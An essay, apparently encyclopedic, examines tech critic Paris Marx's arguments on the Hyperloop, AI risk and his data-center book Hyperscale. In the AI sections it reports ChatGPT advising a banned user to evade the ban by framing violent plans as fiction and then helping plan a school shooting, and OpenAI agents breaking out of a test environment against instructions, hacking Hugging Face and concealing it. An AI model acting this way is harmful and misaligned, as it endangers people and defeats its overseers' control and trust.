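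Vance told Jalopnik that Marx's version was "vaguely accurate but a disingenuous take". He said Musk was reacting to a disappointing rail plan with a thought experiment that anyone could use. Vance did not believe that Musk wanted to kill public transport to keep people in cars.

Marx is right about the main facts. According to Vance's book, Musk hoped the train would be cancelled and did not plan to build the Hyperloop. But "all about" is too strong, because Musk had another aim according to the same passage. Marx suggests elsewhere that Musk proposed the Hyperloop to protect car sales, but this is an inference. Marx conceded to Streetsblog California (2022) that people can debate Musk's intentions, but still thought it clear that Musk was trying to stifle the rail project. In April 2022 Musk said that the Boring Company would attempt a working Hyperloop, but this is weak evidence of what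 he planned in 2013.

Musk's Hyperloop proposal probably did limited damage to the rail project. City Journal, which opposed the project and welcomed Musk's idea, doubted that even a successful Hyperloop demonstration would stop it. The project has had many other problems, especially with money. The Hoover Institution called a $3.1 billion federal grant "a drop in the bucket". Marx told The Overhead Wire that it is fair to question how much effect the Hyperloop had.

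Mark Whittington defended Musk in the Washington Examiner article *Elon Musk's vision for the future is a positive one*, but did not mention the Hyperloop. He accused Marx of presenting a false choice, arguing that a society can explore space while dealing with problems on Earth, and that wealth from space mining might help with those problems. He also argued that Musk can succeed only by selling things people want, whereas Marx's future would need government force.

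The first point has some merit, because Marx's article criticizes the dream of living on Mars but ignores the governments and businesses that pay SpaceX for cheap launches. The second is weaker. Whittington says Marx wants to ban private cars, but the article does not propose this. Whittington also writes as though drivers freely chose a system that governments spent decades subsidizing.

Leo Hollis, who edited *Road to Nowhere*, called Marx a left-leaning "Musk-ologist", a role Marx continued in October 2023 with a four-part podcast series, *Elon Musk Unmasked*. His view of the industry's motives has also hardened. In a later passage, reproduced in the blog post *The Hyperloop was always a scam*, he describes Silicon Valley's whole move into transport, including ride-hailing and self-driving cars, as "an active campaign" to deny the public better transit. Vance's biography gives him some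 evidence of that motive for the Hyperloop, but he has much less for Uber or Waymo, which had the simpler aim of selling rides.

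## Criticism of AI and the book Hyperscale, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months before Marx launched Disconnect, and AI gradually became his main subject. In April 2023 the linguist Emily Bender came on the podcast for the episode *ChatGPT Is Not Intelligent*, and Marx gave Truthout an interview about AI that year.

Marx settled on his main objection to AI early. In a weekly roundup for Disconnect in late 2023, he wrote that people should fear new uses of AI that affect workers and citizens, not "this bullshit about human-like computers enslaving us".

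Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, had been warning that the technology could escape human control. In October 2024, shortly after Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, Marx published *Geoffrey Hinton's misguided views on AI* (Marx, 2024) in the newsletter, arguing that someone can make important contributions to AI without knowing where it is going. That is fair, but critics who are sure that AI won't develop in certain ways may not know where it is going either.

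Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, criticized people like Marx that December in an article called *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. Newton divided critics of AI into those who think it is fake and those who think it is real and dangerous, and sided with the second group. He argued that the skeptics kept listing things AI could not do and paid too little attention to how fast it was improving. Marx called the article a diatribe and an example of a broader problem in technology journalism. In his headline, Marx used Newton's phrase against him, warning that dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences.

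Newton's division doesn't fit Marx well, because Marx thinks AI products are both overrated and dangerous. These views are compatible, since a chatbot can give a violent person useful advice without being especially intelligent. But Newton was right to tell skeptics to watch the rate of improvement, as the events of 2026 showed.

### The September 2026 essay

In September 2026, after several weeks of news coverage about AI threatening humanity, Marx published *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (Marx, 2026). He makes four claims in it:

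1. The harms that AI is already causing matter most.
2. Talk of AI doom, the critics' label for the idea that advanced AI could escape human control and kill or disempower humanity, distracts regulators from those harms.
3. The same talk makes AI products look more capable than they are.
4. The feared scenarios will never happen.

Marx's main example of a present harm is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. The shooter killed two family members and then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school. Months earlier, people at OpenAI had become concerned about violent scenarios the shooter was exploring with ChatGPT. The company banned the account, but its leaders decided not to alert the authorities.

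The shooter then created another account and asked ChatGPT how to avoid a second ban. ChatGPT recommended presenting the scenarios as fiction and leaving out real places. According to Mother Jones reporting that Marx cites, ChatGPT helped the shooter plan the attack over the next eight months. OpenAI now faces dozens of lawsuits from victims and their families, and another from the province. Marx also mentions a shooter who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 after planning the attack with ChatGPT.

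This is a strong case for regulation. A legislature could decide now when an AI company must report a dangerous user, without first settling any argument about the future. Marx goes a little too far when he says that OpenAI could have stopped the shooting, because the police would still have had to act effectively on a report. But OpenAI's decision not to report the user deprived the police of the chance to act.

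The case does not show that present harms matter *most*, because that depends on how likely the larger disaster is. Marx does not have to weigh the two because he thinks the disaster will never happen, but someone who put the chance at 5 percent would have to. People who worry about losing control of AI could also cite Tumbler Ridge as evidence for their view, since OpenAI had banned this person and its product then explained how to get around the ban.

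### Distraction and longtermism

Marx had already applied the argument about distraction to Senator Bernie Sanders. In December 2025, Sanders became the first member of Congress to demand a moratorium on new AI data centers, and in March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one. In *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, Marx (2026) supported the proposal but thought Sanders had misunderstood the technology. Sanders had released a nine-minute video of a conversation with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, whose answers confirmed what his questions suggested. Marx complained that Sanders was basing policy on the industry's exaggerations, including the idea that AI could gain sentience and turn on humanity. Marx preferred Ocasio-Cortez's approach of talking to experts who understand how AI works.

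Sanders is an awkward example of distraction, though, because he was worrying about extinction and campaigning against data centers in the same year. The campaign was also making progress. By the time Sanders discussed it in The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*, New York had passed a moratorium and fourteen other states had considered restrictions.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of the distraction claim in survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Reading about existential risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time, so Marx could still be right about them. Finding a rule on present harms that stalled because politicians were focused on extinction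 risks would support his claim.

Marx traces the talk of doom partly to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. He writes that many people who predict AI doom don't consider climate change much of a threat, and that technology leaders imagine building data centers on other planets to fill with digital "people". For both statements he links to a 2021 Aeon essay by the philosopher Émile P. Torres attacking longtermism. Torres objects to the argument, roughly, that because the future could contain vastly more people than the present, some of them simulated on computers, a disaster that ended humanity would be far worse than one that killed billions but allowed civilization to recover.

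This is partly true. Toby Ord, one of the philosophers who developed longtermism, put the chance of climate change destroying humanity's long-term potential within a century at about 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI. But his estimate covers only permanent catastrophe, so someone can accept it and still expect climate change to kill a great many people.

The link to longtermism also explains less than Marx suggests. If AI might kill everyone within ten years, nearly everybody alive today is at risk, and people can object to that without a theory about digital people.

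### Capabilities and loss of control

Marx has good reasons to distrust AI companies' claims about their products. The companies need investors and customers, and he had watched Uber and Tesla fail to keep their promises about self-driving cars. But by September 2026, much of the evidence for AI's abilities no longer depended on the companies' word. In May, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

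The model was not a product for sale, and a disproof in geometry does not show whether a hospital should trust a chatbot. Marx may well be right about particular products and some of the forecasts of job losses. But "far more capable than they are in practice" was out of date as a general description of AI in 2026.

Marx describes the scenario he rejects as one in which chatbots "gain sentience and go after their creators". Researchers who worry about loss of control are usually concerned that a system, sentient or not, could end up pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. If it were capable enough, it could get around their restrictions and avoid correction, because correction would interfere with that goal.

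Earlier that month, Jacobin, where Marx has often written, had published a reply from his own side of politics. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) answered others on the left who dismiss the danger as "criti-hype", the scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. Phillips grants that the industry oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that many earlier predictions of doom came to nothing. But Phillips points out that the wolf is real in the story of the boy who cried wolf, and that the false alarms leave people slow to respond when it comes.

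Phillips also notes that many of those calling for precautions are academics, regulators and whistleblowers. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this "is not a marketing stunt."

The recent evidence was more concrete. A large group of OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the internet despite explicit instructions to stay off it. They worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their models had also escaped containment during testing. By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving.

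None of this shows that AI will cause human extinction. A system that leaves a test environment has not shown that it could survive a determined effort to shut it down, let alone defeat humanity. But Marx had compared the idea of AI breaking free from its developers to HAL 9000 and the Terminator, and a small version of it had been in the news for weeks. He can reasonably say that extinction is unlikely, but he does not have the evidence to say it will "never" happen.

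He maintained the claim in October. In *Regulation Should Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, an interview for the news program Democracy Now!, he told Goodman (2026) that the idea of AI deciding within ten years to wipe out humanity was "a mix of science fiction and delusion".

Marx could stop saying "never" without changing most of his politics. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* starts from the view that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not it causes extinction, and asks why private companies should have so much power over humanity's future. Marx asks much the same question about data centers.

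### Hyperscale

Riverhead published *Hyperscale: The Ambition and Excess of Big Tech's Data Empires* in the United States and Canada on October 20, 2026, and Profile published it in Britain on November 5. The book grew out of *Data Vampires*, a podcast series that Marx later repeated as *Data Vampires Redux* (Marx, 2026). For one episode he interviewed the Irish politician Bríd Smith and Aurora Gómez Delgado, an organizer with the campaign Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("your cloud dries up my river").

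According to Disconnect's *Why I wrote Hyperscale*, Marx had heard about trouble over data centers in Ireland, Northern Virginia, Chile and The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. He noticed that communities there were already struggling before the AI boom. While much of the discussion was about generative AI, he wanted to write about the buildings and power lines behind it.

Marx visited Northern Virginia in 2025. In an excerpt for The Nation, *What's It Like Inside a Data Center?* (Marx, 2026), he walks through a suburb of Ashburn where a thick wall of trees partly hides a huge white facility and its high-voltage lines. He sits by a neighborhood lake and finds a Microsoft data center on the opposite bank. A local street is named Growth Mindset Lane, which he blames on Microsoft.

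Virginia had nearly 600 data centers in 2025. About 150 were hyperscale, the very large kind that runs cloud services and AI. The state holds more than 13 percent of the world's hyperscale capacity, about double the share of second-place Beijing. Marx also went inside a facility belonging to Digital Realty, which leases whole buildings to cloud providers and rents rack space to companies with their own servers. He cautions that no single data center represents the rest. Some rely on air-conditioning and others more on water, so their effects on a town can differ a lot.

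Data centers used 5 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015, 18 percent in 2022 and 21 percent in 2023, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Most of this growth came before ChatGPT, which supports Marx's account of the timing. It also means that ordinary cloud services, which are harder to dismiss as hype than chatbots, did much of the damage he describes.

Marx told Goodman that technology companies wanted to look like climate leaders in 2019 and 2020 but abandoned their targets to pursue generative AI. Some could not connect to the electricity grid where they were building, so they turned to gas plants on site. Google reported in 2024 that its emissions had risen 48 percent in four years, partly because of data centers.

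The publisher's description on the book's website goes further, saying the greatest threat is "a global environmental disaster already in the making", not AI overlords. That claim is hard to justify from data centers alone. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that they used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity and would use just under 3 percent by 2030. Their effects are much easier to see where they cluster, such as in Ireland and Virginia.

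Google's data centers in The Dalles used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. But Andy Masley, then the head of an effective altruism group in Washington, argued in *The AI Water Issue Is Fake* (2025) that data centers accounted for only about 0.2 percent of the fresh water Americans consumed in 2023, most of it used to generate the centers' electricity. Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* attributes such doubts to a campaign by the technology industry, but this does not rebut Masley's calculation.

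Masley wrote before *Hyperscale* came out, and a national average does not show whether a new data center will strain a dry town's water supply. The objection still weakens the case for stopping data center construction everywhere over water use. Water use is a better reason to refuse permits in dry places or to require cooling that uses less water, though such cooling can use more electricity.

The book's other major claim is that companies are building data centers to meet what its website calls "dubious market demand". The podcast notes for Marx's conversation with Burrington refer to an "overinflated bubble". AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* helps his case with an estimate from the consultancy Bain that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to make the construction profitable, more than the combined 2024 revenue of Amazon, Alphabet, Apple, Meta,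 Microsoft and Nvidia.

This is evidence that investors may lose money, but people can use a service heavily while its owner loses money on it, as Uber's passengers did for years. The argument is also in some tension with the one about energy. If demand is mostly imaginary, companies will cancel many of the new servers or leave them idle, and electricity use will fall short of the forecasts. Marx can reply that a half-empty data center still leaves a town with the building, the power lines and perhaps the bill. He is probably right, but that is a different harm from runaway energy use.

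### The remedy and the reviews

Marx argues that development on this scale is inherently unsustainable and that the public good should come before shareholder profits in directing technology. In *Hyperscale is longlisted for an FT award!* (Marx, 2026), he writes that anyone who wants a different future needs to "wrench power" out of the hands of technology billionaires. In the short term, he sees little to object to in a national moratorium.

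Marx helped write a white paper on digital sovereignty that proposes government-built public data centers, so he does not oppose data centers as such. Public ones would also need land, electricity and cooling, and people would still have to live next to them, but public ownership could change what they are used for and how many a country builds.

The Financial Times longlisted *Hyperscale* for its Business Book of the Year award in August, two months before publication, and called it "polemical". Kirkus described it as a "timely, vigorously researched and written work of tech and advocacy journalism". Publishers Weekly found it urgent and "deeply reported". Profile Books advertises it as one of New Scientist's best books for October. The Atlantic and Rest of World published excerpts, and Wired interviewed Marx.

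Perhaps the most surprising praise for *Hyperscale* came from the *Daily Mail*, a conservative British newspaper, which called it a "passionate, well-argued case for action". Most admirers of *Road to Nowhere* had been on the left, but opposition to data centers is much broader. Marx cites polling in which more than 70 percent of Americans opposed building them near their communities.

### The book tour

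By late 2026 Marx was working openly alongside that opposition. Marx's *Speaking* page lists 32 dates in nine countries between October 10 and December 11, starting with an AI Counter Summit in Dublin. At seven stops in Canada, from Montreal to Vancouver, the program paired him with local people organizing against AI data centers. His London launch was with Foxglove, a group that takes technology companies and governments to court. The Council of Canadians, a campaigning organization, sponsored the tour, according to The Breach's *The threat of hyperscale AI data centres* (2026), a recording of the Toronto event.

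The movement against data centers started without Marx. By his count, opponents blocked 75 major data center projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Hamilton, Ontario, had adopted a moratorium before he spoke there in November, and more than 60,000 Australians had signed petitions for a pause. Marx can tell these groups what happened elsewhere. Someone fighting a planned data center in Leeds, for example, can learn from him how people in Ireland or Chile fought theirs, and which of the companies' promises to check first.
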